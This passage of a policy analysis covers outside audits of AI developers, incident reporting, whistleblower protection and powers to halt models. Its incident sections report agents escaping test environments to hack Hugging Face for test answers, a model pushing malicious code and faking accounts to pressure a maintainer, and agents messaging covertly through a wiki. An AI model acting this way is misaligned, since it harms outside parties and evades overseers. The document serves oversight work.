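| Published documents | "Our framework requires filters that stop 95% of attempts" | Whether the developer ran the test or acted on the result |
| Ordinary use of a released or nearly finished model | "The filters stop 95% of attempts" | How the model behaved in training, and how staff use unreleased models |
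| Internal records and staff | "We finished the test before release and reported every result" | Anything that nobody recorded or mentioned |
| Unreleased models and training data | "Training did not teach the model to evade our monitoring" | Behaviour that nobody thought to look for |

At every level, it is easier to refute a claim than to confirm it. Suppose a company claims that its filters stop 95% of attacks. If an assessor gets past them in 60 of 400 attempts, they stopped only about 85%, which refutes the claim. If the assessor succeeds only ten times, that does much less to confirm it, because a more skilled attacker might do better.

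Even an assessor with deep access may be able to check only a small share of a model's activity. Suppose a developer says its model never tried to evade monitoring in 10 million internal sessions. The assessor reads 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds no attempts. By a standard statistical rule, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about three divided by the sample size, or one session in 1,000. As many as 10,000 of the 10 million sessions could therefore include attempts. If the developer picked the 3,000 sessions, the rule wouldn't apply, because the sample wouldn't be random.

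Outside testers have mostly had ordinary access to models, often shortly before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 those tests covered areas including hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, thinks this comes too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model already in use inside the company could try to sabotage its successor long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which testers can't learn about by questioning the model. Testing is also harder when models notice they are being tested. Apollo wants to work inside AI companies, so it stands to gain from this argument,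 but its point about procedures is hard to dispute.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a scale for comparing such checks in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They define auditing as rigorous verification by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Drafters need a scale like this because a company could satisfy a law that only requires an "audit" with the cheapest kind.

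### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue unintended aims) was low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from less pervasive misalignment.

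Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR received later. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it redacted nothing.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version, withheld from the public, led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

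A regulator should care about the reason for a verdict as well as the verdict itself, because models become more capable. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if the model is misaligned, it is able to cause the catastrophe, and the safeguards fail. A company and an assessor can agree completely on the risk from today's model, but for different reasons, and so disagree about the next one.

| | Misaligned | Able | Safeguards fail | Risk today | Risk if the next model is 50% likely to be able |
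|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Assessor | 10% | 0.2% | 50% | 0.01% | 2.5% |

The assessor's figure for the next model is 50 times the company's. An audit law that required the assessor to state only whether it agreed with the company's conclusion would not capture this difference.

Earlier in the year, METR had similar doubts about another part of Anthropic's reporting, on AI that automates research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk described in the February report was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The argument relied partly on a small survey of how staff used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Even one such error can matter in a small survey, and someone who saw only the totals could not have noticed it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

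METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August version, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public report was more reassuring. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3.

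### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to their own employees'. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started doing so with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

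METR staff had already been working inside the company since August on a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about 2 times their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

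Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is better than an undisclosed redaction, but they can't redo the estimate.

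OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with an agreed scope. All four may publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
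| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It may not publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with access to at least one internal-only model and to models' raw reasoning text. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further requests, but Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.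 The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

That is the main complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. The confirmation rule for Apollo may be the most serious limit. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week and no log shows it, OpenAI can decline to confirm the statement. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

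Even a short delay can make a report less useful. If a company releases a new model every three months, an assessment that takes four months and is published two months later describes a model that is two releases old. OpenAI's assessors can warn the company much sooner, but customers and legislators learn nothing from the assessment until it is published.

### Who should do the checking

These arrangements are voluntary, and the company chose its assessors. The pseudonymous writer Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, works in a building that also hosts people from AI companies, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. Anthropic had likened embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The objection about authority is correct. METR's reviews still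 have some value, because they contain criticism that Anthropic would presumably have preferred not to see in public.

| Who checks | Who chooses them | Source of access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own choice of assessor | The developer | Agreement | The developer can narrow or end the work |
| An assessor the state has approved | The developer or the state, depending on the law | Law or contract | If developers choose, lenient assessors win business |
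| Government staff | The government | Legal powers | The agency may lack people and skill |

California is building a system of state-approved assessors through SB 813's framework and AB 1405's auditor registry. State approval keeps out plainly unqualified assessors, but it doesn't remove the temptation to please clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the approved agencies that gave top ratings to their mortgage securities, many of which then failed. If California later required audits, as Illinois will, the lower compute threshold proposed in AB 1 would increase demand for assessors by covering more developers.

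The EU relies more on government staff. The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand documents from a provider. If those aren't enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can also evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. Its access to the model may include source code. A provider can't remove these powers by contract.

On 24 August, the Office used its power to request information for the first time. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their special duties. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The answers are still the companies' own accounts,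 so the requests mainly give the Office claims that need checking.

To go further, the Office needs staff, and it reportedly has 36 people for evaluation. An assessment as large as Apollo's takes six people four months, so 36 people could complete 18 a year if they did nothing else. That might be enough to examine every major provider once a year, but not every model, and it assumes that all 36 could do what Apollo's specialists do. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

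It would probably work best for government staff to hold the power to demand access and for approved assessors to do most of the detailed work, with the regulator choosing among them. Companies could also continue to grant access voluntarily, since METR has gained access to companies faster than any agency has.

### How checking fails, and what might fix it

A company that pays and selects its assessor can drop one that finds too many problems. METR took no payment for its November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Anthropic's stated criteria also rule out assessors who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But an assessor that wants to return next year still has a reason to avoid displeasing the company. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who come in. The stronger remedy is for the state to collect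 a fee from every developer, assign the assessor, and rotate assignments every few years.

Because the field is small, outsiders can have professional as well as financial ties to the companies. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, on which Ziosi worked, had a co-author from Transluce, another who has since joined Anthropic, and a third who now works for the Californian office that receives developers' risk summaries. An adviser on the paper has since joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, and banning them would leave almost nobody qualified. OpenAI's rules require its assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and observe a cooling-off period, and a law could require both.

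An assessor can also do honest work on too narrow a question. If it finds no problems in OpenAI's largest training run, the public still knows little about the smaller ones. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting from the developer's own safety claims and trying to verify or falsify each one. For the invented developer, the assessor would take the claim "no model has evaded our monitoring" and decide what access it needed to test it, instead of accepting a folder of records and seeing what they support. This works only if the claims cover the important dangers, so the regulator should be able to add others.

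The best answer to redaction is to give the full report to somebody who can act on it. OpenAI's safety committee will get Transluce's full report, which is much better than only managers seeing it, but the committee is part of the foundation's board, not the government. A law could require the company to send the regulator the unredacted version and let it remove material only from the public copy, with a reason for each removal. In an earlier case, Anthropic let outsiders compare the two versions of its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unredacted version and examined what Anthropic had cut from the public one.

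Finally, outside checks can fail because assessors lack skill. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An auditor who knows how to inspect a company's paperwork may confirm that a test took place without noticing that it was too easy. Ziosi and others, writing for Carnegie, want California to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment, since SB 53 depends on somebody being able to verify what companies disclose. One cheap step would be to give would-be assessors a model with known faults and approve only those who find most of them. If the state planted 20 faults and an assessor found six, the state would have reason to doubt that assessor's reports that a model has no faults.

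### Cost, secrecy and security

Companies can fairly object that these audits are expensive. If an assessor costs $400,000 a year, six of them cost $800,000 for four months, or 0.1% of the invented developer's annual revenue. The developer's staff also have to find records and answer questions, which might double the cost. The burden is heavier for a smaller company. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, so the same $800,000 would add nearly 6% to the cost of the run. A legislature could therefore reserve the deepest audits for the developers with the most capable models.

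Some of the work of preparing for outside review is useful in itself, because it can expose gaps in a company's own checks. After searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems in three incidents. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. METR had not yet read those records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

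The objection about secrecy is also partly right. Training methods are worth a great deal to rivals, and publishing the details of a dangerous test could help a criminal. But assessors can read this material under a duty of confidence and leave it out of what they publish. The objection is harder to answer when the evidence for an assessor's conclusion is itself secret, as in METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The public must then trust METR's conclusion or do without it, unless a second assessor, chosen by the regulator, sees the same material and reports whether it agrees.

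Security is the most difficult of the three objections, because each extra person with access to a model's weights is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Using company devices and working on site reduce the danger, and few assessors need to copy the weights, because they can run the model on the developer's machines. Assessors' tests can also do damage directly. All four break-ins Anthropic investigated happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live. A law that requires outside testing should also require assessors and developers to check, before each dangerous test, that the model can't reach any real systems.

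## Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers

An audit shows how a developer works while the auditors are there, so it can miss dangerous faults that appear later. Incident reporting covers the time between audits by requiring the developer to tell the state when something goes wrong. For catastrophic risks, reports of near misses are the most useful, because disasters are too rare to learn from.

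Suppose AI agents at all developers break out of their test environments 200 times a year, and one escape in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe. That is one catastrophe every 50 years. If a better test environment halves the number of escapes, a regulator who counts escapes would see them fall from 200 to 100 within a year, while one who counts only catastrophes would need centuries to notice. To judge how close each escape came to catastrophe, the regulator also needs to know how far the agent got and what stopped it.

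### What companies must report, and how fast

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California now requires them too, and the New York and Illinois acts take effect in January 2027. The table draws on AGORA's copy of SB 53, the EU deadlines in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the New York figure in FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*.

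| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days after the developer discovers it |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
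| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

In California, the ordinary report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and the 24-hour warning goes to the police or another suitable authority. In the EU, reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Code's deadlines apply to companies that have signed it, while the AI Act requires only that reports be made "without undue delay".

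California requires an incident report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A signatory of the EU Code has to describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them, and its own response. It must then update the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final version with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of the resolution.

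California's deadline also starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company that is slow to look gets more time to report. If an agent escapes on 1 March and nobody reads the alert until 20 April, the report is not due until 5 May. The EU deadlines have the same weakness because they start when the company learns that its model was involved, although a reasonable suspicion is enough to start them.

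Neither the EU Code nor California law imposes a general duty to report near misses. California makes one narrow exception, for models that deceive their developers. Under the EU Code, a company may have to update its report on the model after a near miss, and it should include data on near misses in its report on a related serious incident, but a near miss does not start a separate reporting deadline.

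### Employees who speak up

Managers may decide that an incident doesn't qualify, so the laws also protect employees who disagree. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

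Large developers must also offer employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and send the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation. They must share these reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with anyone accused in them. In a lawsuit over retaliation, the employee only has to show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a much higher standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway.

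SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and sees a model copying itself elsewhere must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. But if the company had no duty to report the escape, its silence may not have broken any law. A narrow definition of an incident can therefore leave employees with less protection too. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists. AB 1, the California bill of 7 December 2026, would strengthen the protections, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

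People who work with providers can securely report possible violations of the AI Act through the EU AI Office's Whistleblower Tool. The European Commission promises confidentiality and offers a separate channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. The Code of Practice is weaker on retaliation, which it mentions only among its examples of a healthy attitude to risk inside a company.

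### Three events of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, after reporting it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. However, Foo (2026) reported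 for Reuters that Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately about their incidents before the public knew. Both accounts can be true, since Benifei sits in the Parliament and the companies briefed the Commission.

California's law probably did not require a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four kinds of incident involve injury or mass harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires deception, and it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide that they got around OpenAI's restrictions. Arnold and Llerena think the law's further condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to meet because the damage was limited. New York and Illinois define incidents the same way, so it is also unclear whether their acts would have required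 a report.

Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident to be reported. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that nobody is sure how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably covers this case. The European Digital SME Alliance replies that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also consider the incident reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. The case for a duty to report would have been much weaker if both models had been unreleased.

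OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the Office later judged the documents the two companies had volunteered about their incidents to be insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

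In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It published its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October, and Anthropic published its own assessment that month.

The law probably required no report here either. The model deceived the maintainer rather than the model's developer, so the event does not fit California's fourth category. An attempt that does no harm looks like a near miss under the EU Code. The British government knew about the event because its own institute had run the test. If a private firm had run it, neither SB 53 nor the Code would have required that firm to tell anyone, because both place the duty to report on the company that develops or sells the model.

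On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the American government, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

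No incident-reporting rule appears to have required either company to tell anyone, because no model had escaped, deceived its developer or hurt anybody. Large developers send California confidential risk summaries, but these would include a discovery only if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but this event may be the most consequential of the three, and the rules cover it least.

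### Counting discoveries and contained failures

Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the American definition is that a company must report an event only once it knows that the event involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe, although reports are supposed to produce that knowledge. They would instead require reports of events likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt.

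A company's lawyers could also argue about what is "likely to change" anyone's knowledge. Drafters can leave less room for argument by listing events that a company can find in its logs. For example, a report could be due whenever a model reaches a system outside its test environment, uses a password that nobody gave it, or acts against an outsider without authorisation. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify, and so would the British test if the law also placed the duty on testers.

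Discoveries by models need a separate reporting requirement, because nothing has gone wrong when a model makes one. A law could require developers to report any serious, exploitable weakness that their models find in widely used software or encryption. It should exclude the ordinary bugs that models now find in large numbers, which developers can report directly to the software's maintainers.

### Who should see the reports

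Publishing the details of a cryptographic weakness would help attackers, but users can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. The first report should therefore go to a government agency that can organise the repair, followed by a public warning that leaves out the method. Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this voluntarily. A legal duty would also bind a company that preferred to keep the discovery for itself.

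SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. Arnold and Llerena criticise other state laws that restrict sharing companies' assessments of internal use, which are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security. They also note that the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. With such agreements, allies would depend less on one government's decision to brief them.

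Benifei's complaint concerns the legislators who write the rules. They can learn of an incident from the news even when the regulator already knows about it. The law could require the regulator to send the responsible parliamentary committee a confidential notice within a few days.

### Too many reports, or too few

A broad reporting duty could produce more reports than the regulator can examine. If one in 10,000 of the hypothetical developer's 10 million internal sessions includes an attempt to get around a restriction, the developer has 1,000 events to report. Examining them at four hours each would take one official more than two years. The developer could instead report the totals by type every quarter and describe the ten worst events in full, while the regulator picks 20 others at random to examine. Those 30 events would take 120 hours, or three weeks. Without the random sample, the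 developer alone would decide which events were serious enough to examine.

Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports for most events, partly because engineers can then deal with an emergency before reporting it. Where speed matters, they suggest that the law could require a simple notice first and a full report later.

A company that expects punishment for every report has a reason not to look for incidents. The Commission therefore does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. This rule is sensible as long as it protects the act of reporting and does not excuse the conduct reported.

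A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. In the spring, OpenAI agents spent two months on a dormant German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Next Web wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report on the case, but Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Outside researchers also found that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws there, and the Commission told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report.

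Both cases happened before the Hugging Face break-in, so early reports might have prompted questions about how OpenAI contained its agents. But a duty to report would have achieved little if OpenAI had not yet noticed the cases. Incident rules therefore also need to require monitoring and let outsiders report. California already lets the public report critical safety incidents, although its Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review those reports.

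The office has published no figures on incidents. Its first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymous totals. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, since even the Hugging Face break-in may not have qualified. Ziosi and others, writing for Carnegie, want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The annual report would be more useful if it also gave the number of voluntary and public reports, and the time between each incident and its discovery.

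## Powers to stop a model or slow development

An incident report does little good if the agency that receives it has no power to act. As of December 2026, the European Commission can order a company to fix, restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. California has no such power, although its legislators have introduced bills that would let the state suspend models and limit how fast companies use AI to build better AI.

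### Six powers in order of strength

For each power, a law has to specify what triggers it, who decides to use it, where the company can appeal and how to check whether the company has obeyed.

| Power | Enacted or proposed | Trigger | Who decides | Appeal | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require a fix | Enacted in the EU | A breach of duty, or serious concern about a systemic risk | European Commission | EU courts | Repeat the test that the model failed |
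| Delay a release | Enacted in the EU, as a limit on sales; proposed in California | Much the same in the EU; an emergency in California | European Commission; California's Office of Emergency Services | EU or California courts | Check that no customer has access |
| Restrict or recall a model | Enacted in the EU | An extreme case | European Commission | EU courts | Try to use the model from inside the EU |
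| Order a shutdown | Proposed in California and Congress | An emergency, or a "serious and immediate danger" | A state or federal agency | State or federal courts | Rehearse the shutdown, then check the servers |
| Limit AI-run AI research | Proposed in California and by Anthropic's chief executive | A date in the law, or the completion of a new model | The legislature, then an agency | State or federal courts | Audit the records of computing use |
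| Pause or ban development | Proposed in California and Congress | The law itself | The legislature | A constitutional challenge | Monitor large data centres |

Every power in the table stronger than a recall is still a proposal, but in June 2026 the American government used export controls with much the same effect as a shutdown order.

### What the EU can already do

The Commission usually starts with a structured dialogue, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The provider can offer commitments, such as better filters or a later release, and the Commission can make them binding. If that fails, the Commission can order the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. According to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, the Commission can also evaluate a model before release. The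 provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the Commission doesn't have to rely entirely on the companies' own evidence.

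These powers concern what a company offers in the EU, so the EU is better equipped to stop a dangerous product than to slow the research that leads to one. A model that the Commission withdraws from the EU market can stay on sale in Brazil or Japan, and a model used only to help its developer's researchers may never be subject to the Commission's powers.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). The company disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), presumably because it could not quickly check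 everyone's nationality.

The US government ordered Anthropic to halt foreign access to its newest models after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). It gave the company no specific details of its concern (Reuters, 2026, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access*). Anthropic obeyed but called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access, still without learning the reason (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

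The episode shows that a government can take a model offline within about a day, as long as the model runs on servers its developer controls. But the process was poor, because the government did not state what triggered the order, so nobody outside it can judge whether the order prevented an attack or wasted nearly three weeks. The right of appeal was also weak, because Congress has exempted decisions under the main export control statute from most of the court review that applies to other agencies' decisions.

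The order also shows why people worry about abuse. Zafar notes that the restrictions came after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in a dispute over how the military could use its models. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that in August a federal court found one such designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, while in September an appeals court upheld another under a different law. Neither ruling concerned the June order. But people will suspect an improper motive when a government already in a dispute with a company shuts down its products without giving a reason.

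### California's shutdown proposal

California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations in November that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their own models. According to Newsweek, AB 1 would put the state's shutdown power into law by letting the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. Newsom had vetoed a "kill switch" in 2024. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier draft of SB 53 required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model, but not to keep that ability.

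Three US representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would let the federal government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence would be enough, so an official would have to decide under pressure.

Some vagueness is unavoidable, because no law can list every possible emergency. But a law could name a few events that always count as emergencies, such as a model copying itself to a server outside the company, or staff failing to cut off a misbehaving agent within an hour. The official would then need to use judgement only in other cases, where the law could set a stricter standard of proof.

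A shutdown order also has to work in practice. The Bureau of AI calls an order "a paper control" if nobody can carry it out or nobody has mapped its effects on other systems. If a hospital's triage desk runs on the model, staff need to know what to do when it goes offline, even at night. Regulators should therefore require drills that include some of the developer's customers.

### Speed limits on AI research

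A shutdown power is for a danger that someone has noticed, while limits on AI-run research are meant for the risk that models might improve faster than anyone can check them. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. The November recommendations would let the state cap it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026)). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his November essay, proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a wait of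 only 14 days for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

If a company finishes a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves 76 days in which each model can help develop its successor. A 60-day wait leaves 30 days, and a 90-day wait leaves none, so researchers always work with the previous model. Amodei's company would still get most of the benefit of each new model under its voluntary rule.

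SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, would make a company wait before using a model to automate frontier research. During the wait, the company could still sell the model, test it and use it for security. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the waiting period would start on 1 April 2027, together with a cap on the share of computing that a company may use for frontier research. The bill leaves the length of the wait and the size of the cap blank. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could add further limits or require a minimum amount of computing for safety.

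A cap on the share of a company's computing used for research is weaker than a cap on the amount. If a company with 50,000 chips uses 60% of them for research, a 30% cap cuts its research chips from 30,000 to 15,000. If the company then doubles its total to 100,000 chips, the cap again allows 30,000 for research. The Office of Emergency Services would then have to lower the share or set another kind of limit.

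Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they describe several ways around it. The most important is that both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They think a new model below that threshold could already outperform the older, larger models that would still be available during a wait of several months. The hypothetical developer's distilled student model, with 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, would be exempt if the state counted only the student's own training. A company could also leave research to a start-up that uses its models without any waiting period, and then buy or copy the results.

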